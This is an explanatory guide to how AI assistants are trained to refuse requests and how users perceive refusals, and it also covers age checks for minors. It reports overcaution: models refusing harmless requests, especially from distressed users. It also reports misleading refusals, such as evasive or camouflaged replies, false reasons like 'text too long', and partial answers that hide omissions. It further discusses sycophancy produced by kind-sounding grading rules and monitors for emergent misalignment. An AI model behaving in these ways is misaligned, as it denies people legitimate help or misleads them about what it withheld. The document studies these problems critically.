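Human raters can also teach a model to refuse badly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases at OpenAI. In one, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. In the other, a model trained on raters' comparisons refused every harmless request in the team's test. The comparisons contained too few examples of needless refusals, so the reward model scored such refusals almost as highly as useful answers. The safety comparisons caused this even though they made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

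Mu and colleagues' solution was to break the policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A separate language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply. The developer multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary preference score:

Total reward = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

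Here φ is the probability that a statement is true, and w is its weight, which is negative for faults.

For example, suppose a café owner asks for a fake review accusing a competitor of poisoning customers. The model produces three candidate refusals:

- **Lecture:** "Lying about a rival is disgraceful, and a decent person wouldn't ask. I won't write it."
- **Evasion:** "Reviews matter a lot to small cafés, and there are many ways to stand out."
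- **Plain refusal:** "I'm sorry, but I can't write a false review."

In an invented example, the weights are +0.5 for an apology, −2 for judgmental language and +1 for a clear statement of refusal.

| Reply | Preference score | Apology | Judgmental | Clear refusal | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Evasion | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Plain refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

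The lecture's total, for instance, is 1.2 + (0.5 × 0) − (2 × 0.9) + (1 × 1) = 0.4. The lecture ranks first and the plain refusal last on the preference score alone. Adding the rules reverses this order, so training now makes the plain refusal more likely.

Mu and colleagues set their main weights with a program rather than by hand. They generated replies of known quality, such as a perfect refusal and a judgmental one, and the program adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better reply in each pair scored at least a point higher. Each type of reply has only about 20 weights, so this takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 replies themselves, to refine the grader's instructions.

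They compared the result with a model trained only to be helpful and with one trained on raters' safety comparisons, after correcting the imbalance in that data.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe replies to risky prompts from real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Raters' safety comparisons | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules removed most of the unsafe replies with little increase in needless refusals. The raters' version was still the safest, so a developer who cares far more about harmful answers than needless refusals might prefer it. The last column relies on the same kind of statements used to train the rule-based model, which could inflate that model's score, but two independent filters gave it similar scores.

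The method depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, and models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. Rules also work better for faults that are easy to detect, such as apologizing, than for condescension, which can be worded politely.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe reply

Rule-based rewards still require someone to decide which requests the model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from basing training on that decision with GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had fully answered one technical request but refused a reworded version asking for the same information. It had learned to react to how suspicious a request sounded. Safe-completion training instead scores a reply by what it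 would let someone do.

The reward is a product of two scores, each between 0 and 1:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score either by doing what the user asked or by declining with a clear reason and a useful alternative. A reply that commits a serious violation gets a safety score of zero and therefore no reward, however helpful it is.

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods, but not instructions. If the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, then with invented scores, detailed instructions might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an overview with advice on protecting a car 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A system that rewarded only correct refusals would not have encouraged the model to write the overview.

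Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scoring method, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. The gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small.

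Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also preferred the new method. They found its replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the old method's more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the new method's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old method's, and the share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower.

The remaining errors were also less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole difference, but the controlled comparison showed a shift in the same direction. It also showed slightly more failures on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were probably less severe.

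Multiplying the scores also has a weakness. A reply with perfect helpfulness and a safety score of 0.8 gets 0.8 overall, more than the 0.7 for the harmless overview of car theft. The model can therefore learn to commit small safety violations when they make a reply much more useful, unless the safety score falls steeply for them.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version, which keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. The user can then see that the assistant has declined something.

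### Training on a written description

A developer can also start from a document, such as a set of rules or a description of the assistant's character. Yuan and colleagues did this with safety rules during fine-tuning, before they applied the rewards. They put the relevant rules in the prompt and had a model reason about them and write an answer. A second model, also given the rules, discarded unsafe answers. They then trained a model on the user's original message, the reasoning and the answer, but left out the rules, so that it learned to behave as if the rules were in its prompt.

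The same steps could teach a model to be curious, frank or patient, though Yuan and colleagues' results concern only safety. A description can guide behaviour in situations that no example covers, but it relies more on the judgement of the model interpreting it, which may interpret a positive word in an undesirable way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this risk. They had Claude Opus turn 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, into instructions for grading replies. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness instructions gave credit to replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony instructions favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

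The researchers then used each set of instructions to train a small model, and did the same with instructions that rewarded the opposite quality. Models trained towards the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that training on a kind-sounding description can make a model flatter users, but not that most such descriptions do. A developer can catch the problem early by reading the grading instructions and testing them on conversations in which the user is plainly wrong.

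### Persona vectors

All these methods judge a model by what it writes. In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a way to look for a trait inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. A persona vector is a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as rudeness or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain how to find one:

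1. Write two opposing instructions, such as one for hostile replies and one for polite replies.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Have a judge model discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
4. Average the model's internal activity over each group of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

Vector for rudeness = average activity when rude − average activity when polite

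Adding the vector to the model's activity while it writes makes its replies ruder, and subtracting it should make them less rude. In OLMo-3, usable vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of the initial training on text, and they still affected the finished assistant. Later training therefore seems to reduce rudeness without removing the model's capacity for it.

Developers can track the vectors during training to detect drift, because full behaviour tests are expensive to repeat. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran 115 neutral prompts through a language model every ten training steps. They measured how far its average activity had moved along the vectors for seven traits, including honesty and sycophancy. They then used a simple statistical model to predict from these shifts whether more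 than 6% of the language model's answers would be misaligned.

In 468 checks on unfamiliar training data, this monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 harmful training runs, it warned by the time the model's behaviour became dangerous. But harmless training can move a model a long way along these directions too, so an alarm should prompt a behaviour test. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that a developer may need to recalibrate the monitor for a different model or training method. Rudeness wasn't among the seven traits, so a developer worried about insults would have to add it.

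**Screening data.** The same idea can help find the training examples responsible for a trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks examples by how strongly they push a model towards traits such as sycophancy, and checks the ranking by removing the top examples and retraining. This method could find flattering or contemptuous dialogues that a search for particular words would miss. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) planted unwanted traits in training data and found that removing individual words or word fragments worked less reliably when a trait was broad and diffuse. Tone is often diffuse, because a reply can be cold without containing any cold words.

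**Preventing the trait.** Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already produces the sycophancy found in the training examples, the model learns less of it from them. Removing the vector should then remove much of the sycophancy.

Tang and colleagues tested the technique on three small models whose training data would otherwise have made them almost completely sycophantic. It removed only some of the sycophancy. At the highest setting, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, which supports the main argument for the technique.

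But refusals changed. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while a second test showed no change and a third showed a slight improvement. The same technique applied to invented facts made all three models comply with far fewer harmful requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the figures could easily shift, but they are still a good reason to run more than one refusal test after changing a model's personality.

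### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers have measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of questions published in 2023. Its harmless questions contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program. By 2024 the test was too easy to show much about over-refusal. Mu and colleagues trained a model on raters' comparisons of responses. It answered 95.5% of the 198 XSTest questions they used, but refused 15.3% of harmless prompts in their human evaluation, which also included messages from real chats.

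More recent figures depend heavily on the model and the questions. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmless requests from XSTest and two other collections. Llama-3.1-8B gave no useful answer to 18.2% of them, and Qwen3-8B to 5.7%. These collections deliberately include requests that look risky, so rates in everyday use should be lower. Both models are small and much less capable than today's leading assistants.

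The researchers then put a statement of distress before each request and left the request unchanged. One request was for help constructing a story that resembled a deception. Llama answered it after a calm opening, but refused and suggested a mental health professional when the user began by saying that their thoughts were racing and they felt deeply distressed.

| Harmless requests without a useful answer | Neutral | With distress |
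|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 22.9% |

Llama's increase amounts to only a handful of requests, but Qwen's rate quadrupled. The size of the problem also depends on how the replies are counted. When the researchers sorted the replies to 128 distressed requests by hand, they found 30 from Llama and 18 from Qwen that didn't answer the question, while the rates in the table would give about 27 and 29. Some of the replies that didn't answer were sympathetic and contained no refusal.

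Miao and colleagues also developed a correction to the models' internal activity. It raised the number of useful answers from 98 to 112 of the 128 for Llama, and from 110 to 119 for Qwen. Llama still complied with no harmful requests, but Qwen's compliance rate for such requests rose from 0.5% to 2.1%, and its general-knowledge score fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Of the 61 Qwen answers that had acknowledged the user's distress, 18 became purely factual.

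A business that can't alter a model's internals might try instructing it to avoid needless refusals. In this experiment, one such prompt cut Llama's refusal rate on requests from distressed users from 21.4% to 15.1% but raised Qwen's from 22.9% to 41.2%. A developer who controls the training data can do better by including ordinary questions from distressed people, paired with replies that answer the question and acknowledge the distress. The data also needs cases where the distress changes what a safe answer would be, or the model may learn to ignore real warning signs.

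## Wording a refusal

An assistant can refuse the right requests and still word its refusals badly. Refusals differ in whether they give a reason, apologise, criticise the user or offer an alternative.

### How models refuse now

In Li and colleagues' test of 16 models, 77% of replies to harmful requests did not comply. The share was 95% for violent crimes but only 47% for specialised advice. The researchers classified each reply first by what it did, then by the reason it gave for not complying, and finally by its wording, including any apology, criticism or offer of other help.

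The table shows the reasons, with invented examples for a user who wants a forged doctor's note.

| Reason given | Share of refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "A forged note could get the doctor into trouble, so I won't write one." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't let me write forged documents." |
| Inability | 1% | "I don't have the ability to write medical notes." |

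"Ethics" here covers any reason to do with harm, illegality or impropriety, so it includes the mild example in the table and would also include "Forgery is disgraceful". The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that most refusals are lectures.

The refusals were firmly worded. About 90% included an explicit no, none contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure I should", and only 3% began with an explanation. More than half (55%) included an offer to help with something else.

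OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0–4%. Developers can control whether models apologise, since OpenAI's grading rules in 2024 checked refusals for a short apology, but Li and colleagues could not tell whether either company had dropped apologies on purpose. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbots tended to open a refusal contritely and then pass moral judgement on the request. Newer models seem to still pass judgement, but without the contrite opening.

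Refusals also differ greatly between models. 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals included an ethical reason, while 92% of the older GPT-4o's refusals included no reason at all. A business that switches models can therefore change how its assistant refuses requests without editing its prompt.

Refusals about suicide and self-harm expressed the most sympathy and the least criticism, but about 40% still presented what the user asked for as wrong. Some of these may have been fairly mild, because the researchers counted a reply as critical if it called the act "harmful". Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude because people with thoughts of suicide or self-harm often already feel ashamed.

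Some of the sympathy was misplaced. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, one model advised them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of hurting others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can offend as much as open criticism, because it suggests the user is ill. That is a fair point if the user is writing a crime novel, but a user with violent urges may need the referral.

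An AI judge did most of the labelling. It matched the human labels for 72 of 77 reasons, but was less reliable on finer points, such as whether a suggestion implied that the request was wrong. The study examined only the text of the refusals, so it doesn't show how users react to them.

### One request answered in five ways

Suppose a student writes, "Ella froze in her presentation today. Write something for the class group chat so everyone laughs at her." The five kinds of reply that Zheng and colleagues compared might look like this.

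| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I won't write that. The whole class would see it, and it would be hard for Ella to live down." |
| Redirection | "I won't write a joke about Ella, but I could help with a funny post about presentations in general." |
| Partial compliance | "Jokes about school go down well in group chats. Short ones about something everybody saw usually get the most laughs." |
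| Full compliance | "Ella has now spent longer staring at slide one than she spent making it." |

Full compliance gives the student what he wants but harms Ella. She isn't in the conversation, so measures of user satisfaction won't include her.

The direct refusal protects Ella but leaves the student unsure whether the problem is the joke, her name or the group chat, so he may reword the request and try again. The explained refusal gives him a reason to think about, but he can also argue with it ("She'll find it funny"). A longer explanation could easily turn into a lecture.

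A chatbot that redirects states the limit and offers an alternative, but it has to guess what the student wants. An offer of general jokes helps if he wants to be funny, but not if he is angry with Ella.

The partial answer is the most pleasant of the four refusals and probably the worst for this request. The student may think the assistant has misunderstood him and ask again more precisely. It also doesn't fully protect Ella, because he could use the advice to write a better joke about her himself.

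A good reply could explain the refusal and offer an alternative: "I won't write a joke about Ella, because the whole class would see it. If you want to make them laugh, you could say, 'Public speaking tip: the projector can smell fear.'" This reply includes the alternative joke instead of asking whether he wants one. If he is angry with Ella, he can still say so, and the assistant can help with that instead.

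### Which refusals users prefer

In an early study, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and one that diverted the user to something else. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked the diverting one.

Zheng and colleagues ran a larger test with 480 American adults. Each participant considered eight questions, imagining a harmless reason for asking four of them and a harmful reason for asking the other four. They then rated a prepared reply to each. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published results.

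| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | How transparent it seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

Users were much more satisfied and much less frustrated with partial compliance than with the other refusals. Explaining a refusal and redirecting the user were about equally satisfying, but the explanation seemed more open.

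In the last column, participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though Zheng and colleagues had designed the partial replies to give no sign that anything was missing. People can judge only how open a reply seems, so these ratings can't show whether a reply misled them.

The questions probably exaggerate the advantage of partial compliance, because they all looked innocent, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. A flat refusal to discuss a balanced diet is baffling, while a vague answer may contain most of what the person wanted. The student who wants a joke about Ella would get much less from a vague answer.

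In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people apparently minded a refusal less when they had imagined a harmful motive and so knew the refusal was justified. Added together, the effects in the paper's statistical model put satisfaction after a direct refusal about 3.9 points below a full answer for people who had imagined a harmless motive, and about 3.0 points below for those who had imagined a harmful one. The paper reports the opposite, that a harmful motive made reactions to refusals worse, but its published figures don't support this. The model treats the user's motive, the kind of reply and whether the reply suited the motive as separate influences, but the first two completely determine the third, so the effects have a clear meaning only when added together.

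Votes from real users are consistent with this. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people see two replies to their message and pick the better one or declare a tie.

| Reply | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% |
| Refusal for a technical reason | 16% |
| Refusal for an ethical reason | 8% |

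Users penalized refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was longer and closer to what they had asked about. Answers with an ethical warning did as well as ordinary ones, so users seem to object more to being denied an answer than to hearing a moral concern. Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones, but the moral reason may not be the cause, because the two kinds followed different requests. The site also shows each refusal beside another model's reply, which often answers the question, and this makes any refusal look bad.

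Refusing often may weaken the benefit of an explanation. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 American adults read an AI's replies to 18 factual questions. The AI refused none, two or four of them, depending on the group. Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a short reason, such as conflicting information.

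| Satisfaction with refusals (1 to 5) | No reason | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The smaller increase, with four refusals, could easily be due to chance. The AI had only two reasons to give, so people refused four times saw each reason twice, and the reasons may have started to sound like stock phrases. A business whose assistant often refuses should probably reduce needless refusals before it improves their wording.

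Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Yet their overall opinion of the AI was about the same whether it refused or not, at least over 18 questions. These refusals were about missing knowledge, not harm, so the results apply only loosely to a request like the joke about Ella.

Users like full compliance best even when they imagine a harmful motive, so a developer can't choose refusals by satisfaction alone. Automated scoring has a different bias. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, including GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last. Several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was harmful. Training on such scores would push a model towards the refusals users like least.

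### Refusing someone in distress

A refusal can hurt more when the user has come for comfort. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants read examples of refusals, mostly from news stories and Reddit posts, which favour bad experiences. They rated the refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average ratings were near the middle, at 3.6 from users and 4.1 from professionals.

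One man interviewed had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though a couple had not when he was young. It said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor, which he found "infantilizing". Suggestions to take a walk outside upset a disabled woman. Another man was angry when ChatGPT refused to continue and told him to get help, but he later decided that it "did the right thing". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

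The professionals mostly supported referring people to human help, because they considered the alternatives too risky. But one warned that someone who gets only a crisis number may feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would prefer, since even a small choice reminds them that they have some control. Some users wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing, which might have prevented the refusal to the man who was only talking about getting older.

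These ideas suggest a reply such as "I won't give you that information. It sounds as though tonight is very hard, and you haven't done anything wrong by telling me. Would you rather call a crisis line or text one? We can keep talking while you decide." The reply states the limit, avoids blame and doesn't end the conversation. This example is only an illustration, and a business should have clinicians review the wording it uses.

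Tang and colleagues note that California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Operators can still word the referral so that it sounds less like a dismissal.

### Whether a soft refusal hides the limit

Supporters of soft refusals argue that they upset people less, and the user studies mostly support this. Critics reply that a soft refusal can leave the user unsure whether the assistant has refused. A woman interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that explicit refusals had made her feel ashamed, but that softer ones seemed "camouflaged" among paragraphs that appeared to continue the conversation. She ended up preferring explicit refusals because "they're easy to identify".

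Her complaint may become more common. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested whether models would repeat Wikipedia text about social issues. Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave replies that implied some cooperation but did not do what the user had asked. These results may differ from Li's, in which 90% of refusals were explicit, because Li used harmful prompts. Models may refuse obviously criminal requests explicitly but be evasive about requests that are merely sensitive.

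Evasion can be dangerous when someone relies on the answer. Suppose a woman asks how to check whether her ex-partner has put tracking software on her phone. An assistant might give only vague advice about updating her apps, because details could also help people who install such software. If it doesn't say that it left anything out, she may conclude that her phone is safe. The assistant could prevent this by adding, "I've left out the technical details, so this isn't a full check. A domestic abuse service can help you do one."

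False reasons cause a similar problem. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-4.1 often refused, saying that a text was too long or complex. If the real obstacle is the subject, a user who believes this explanation will waste time cutting the text into pieces. The woman who disliked camouflaged refusals praised a message from Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it blamed the system and not her. The message is kind, but if the company has permanently banned the topic, it is also untrue and suggests that she should try again later.

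Whether soft wording leads people to try again is unknown, because none of these experiments followed users to see if they repeated or reworded the request. Users might try again after a vague refusal because they didn't notice it, or after a blunt one because they are annoyed or don't know what the problem was. They can also go elsewhere. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her.

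Asking a question first is another way to soften a refusal. In a preliminary study for *Beyond Compliance* (Qin et al., 2026), a creative writer said that being asked why they wanted something would make a refusal "gentler". The researchers then showed 22 writers several kinds of refusal to ordinary writing requests. The writers' preferences varied with the person, the stage of the work and the role they wanted the AI to play. In one kind of refusal, the AI asked about the writer's motive and then refused whatever the answer was. A real assistant shouldn't do this, because the question implies that a good answer could change the outcome.

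Even a sincere question about a user's purpose is a limited safeguard, because the user can lie. Researchers posing as teenagers got harmful answers from ChatGPT by giving a short, false reason. The assistant should therefore ask only if it could safely help someone who lied. For example, it can ask whether a cruel speech is for a play, because a speech for an invented character does little harm even if there is no play.

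There is still a good case for a plain "no". It takes a second to read, leaves no doubt about the answer and gives the user nothing to bargain over. It also doesn't reveal to a determined attacker which part of the request to change. These advantages matter most when the request involves a serious crime, or when the user has already heard the reason and is asking for the third or fourth time. They matter much less when the question is ambiguous and the user is probably harmless.

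For most other requests, an assistant can be both gentle and clear, because it can treat the user kindly while stating what it won't do. For example, it could say, "I can see why you're angry with her, but I won't write that." The five-way comparison can't show how well users would like such replies, because its best-liked refusal was also its least explicit. An experiment could compare a partial answer with the same answer plus a sentence saying what was left out, to measure how much users' approval depends on not knowing about the omission.

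### When a moral reason helps

Moral reasons can be the most honest ones for a refusal, though they have a bad reputation because they often sound like accusations. Suppose a student asks the assistant for a message mocking Ella, and it refuses because the message would hurt her. Saying "my guidelines don't allow it" would hide that objection and make the refusal sound like a technicality. If the assistant explains how the message could affect Ella, the student may decide not to write one himself.

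The reason for a refusal should be about what would happen, not about what sort of person would ask. The student can weigh a fact like "The whole class would see it", while "That's a cruel thing to want" only judges him. The assistant also knows far more about the likely effect of the message than about the character of the student, who may be a bully or may be someone Ella mocked last week.

Giving a moral reason for a refusal is riskier when the assistant could be wrong about the request. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she had asked ChatGPT about ritual uses of a prayer and it replied that it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. She found its responses insulting. Li and colleagues also cite work by Pattison and colleagues (2026), in which models declined to help people get around rules even when the rules were unjust or absurd. A moral explanation would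 make that mistake worse by telling someone with a reasonable complaint that they are in the wrong.

Policy is a better reason to give than a moral objection when the limit is a business decision. A bank's assistant that doesn't discuss investments can say so and tell the customer whom to ask, because wanting investment advice isn't immoral.

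## Setting the assistant up for minors

A business whose assistant may attract children has to decide whether to let them use it, how to recognise them, and what to change when it does.

### Whether to admit minors at all

Some companies keep minors away from open-ended chat. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude apps to be at least 18. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, and that parents can see reports on their child's activity.

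Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the platform is still running but will close unless a buyer keeps it open. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", so it is unclear how much losing the teenagers who used its chat contributed to the bankruptcy.

Meta had already restricted which AI characters teenagers could use when it said in January 2026 that it would suspend their access to all of them while it built a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, reports that Meta also agreed in August to broad changes to protect children on its platforms.

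| Product | Are minors allowed? | Main difference for them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | From 13 | A set of protections called ChatGPT for Teens |
| Gemini | Yes, and under-13s if a parent allows it through Google's Family Link | Stricter content rules, and a parent can switch it off for under-13s |
| Meta AI | From 13 | Suspension of AI characters announced in January 2026, and parents can see topics |
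| Character.AI | From 13 | No open-ended chat |
| Claude | No | None, since minors may not have accounts |

A minimum age alone does not keep children out, as the Common Sense Media survey showed. A child who lies about their age gets the adult version, which is worse for them than a version made for teenagers.

Whether to exclude minors or admit them with protections depends on how useful the product is without its risky features. A homework helper is nearly as useful without flirting. A companion app sells the relationship itself, so there may be no safe version for teenagers, and excluding minors from open-ended chat makes sense. A general assistant that teenagers will use even if its terms forbid it should probably admit them and protect them.

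### How to know who is a minor

Asking for a date of birth is inexpensive and private, but children can easily give a false one, so OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. The prediction can move an account into the teenage version even if its owner registered as an adult.

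If the system wrongly restricts an adult, they can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country.

Any such predictor makes two kinds of mistake, and their numbers depend on how many minors use the product. Suppose an assistant has a million users, of whom 10% are minors. The predictor recognises 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Then:

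- Minors missed = 100,000 × 12% = 12,000
- Adults restricted = 900,000 × 5% = 45,000

About a third of the restricted accounts (45,000 of 133,000) belong to adults. The next table compares this with a stricter setting of the same predictor and with a workplace tool that few minors use. All the figures are invented except the 88%, which comes from a press report.

| | General assistant | Same assistant, stricter setting | Workplace tool |
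|---|---|---|---|
| Minors among a million users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Minors recognised | 88% | 97% | 88% |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Minors missed | 12,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Adults restricted | 45,000 | 135,000 | 49,500 |
| Adults' share of restricted accounts | 34% | 58% | 85% |

The stricter setting protects 9,000 more teenagers and restricts 90,000 more adults, or ten adults per teenager. That may be acceptable if the adults lose only some roleplay and can get it back with a selfie. In the workplace tool, most people who get the teenage version are adults, so asking employers to confirm ages would work better.

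Most of the error rates for OpenAI's age-detection system are not public. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder described the result as millions of misclassified minors. OpenAI's announcement of the system gave no error rates, and nobody has published how often it classifies adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenage version, but complaints are a poor guide to the balance of errors because minors who get the adult version have no reason to complain.

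The more the adult and minor versions differ, the more each age-check mistake matters. A company that makes its adult version riskier therefore needs a better age check. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would write erotica, and its own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it, partly because minors would find a way to use it. OpenAI delayed the feature in March 2026.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, describes a more basic failure, in which test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. These accounts can't show how often the predictor misses real teenagers, because adult testers may use ChatGPT at different hours and in different ways. But an assistant doesn't need to predict a user's age to respond to a stated one. A business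 can have its assistant apply the teenage rules for the rest of any conversation in which the user claims to be a minor. At worst, an adult who lied about their age would get cautious answers.

The frustrated adults in TechRadar's report felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or document, that Persona deletes them within seven days, and that it learns only a date of birth or an estimated age. This limits the damage from a leak at OpenAI, but users still have to trust Persona. Predicting age also intrudes on privacy, since it draws on what people discuss and when. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they verify it, so someone who dislikes being profiled may have to give Persona a selfie or document to end it, though they can also object by email. Neither intrusion seems justified for an assistant that discusses nothing more sensitive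 than train times.

### What ChatGPT changes for a teenager

OpenAI's settings for minors are the best example because it has published more detail about them than the other companies in the table have about theirs. Its Under-18 Principles of December 2025 make four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage real-world support, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to set clear expectations. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the product built on these principles. The product launched on 18 August and is a set of instructions, filters and interface features, not a separate model.

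Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. The table shows its findings beside OpenAI's descriptions.

| Subject | What OpenAI describes | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | Extra care, fewer depictions of self-harm, encouragement to seek help offline | Missed more than one in four crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary across mental health conditions |
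| Eating disorders | Less content promoting extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming | No alert to parents after long chats about disordered eating |
| Sexual content | No sexual or romantic roleplay, even if it is not explicit | Refusals of explicit sexual roleplay held up |
| Claims to have feelings | No romantic language, no suggestion that it has feelings or is conscious | Still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person |
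| Parental alerts | Notices to linked parents in "limited high-risk situations" | None on more than a dozen new accounts |

The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it improves. It also reported that some protections got worse after the launch. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a single test because it used the same prompts and type of account, but OpenAI may also have changed something else that month, such as the model itself. The Institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, though it says it has full control over its findings.

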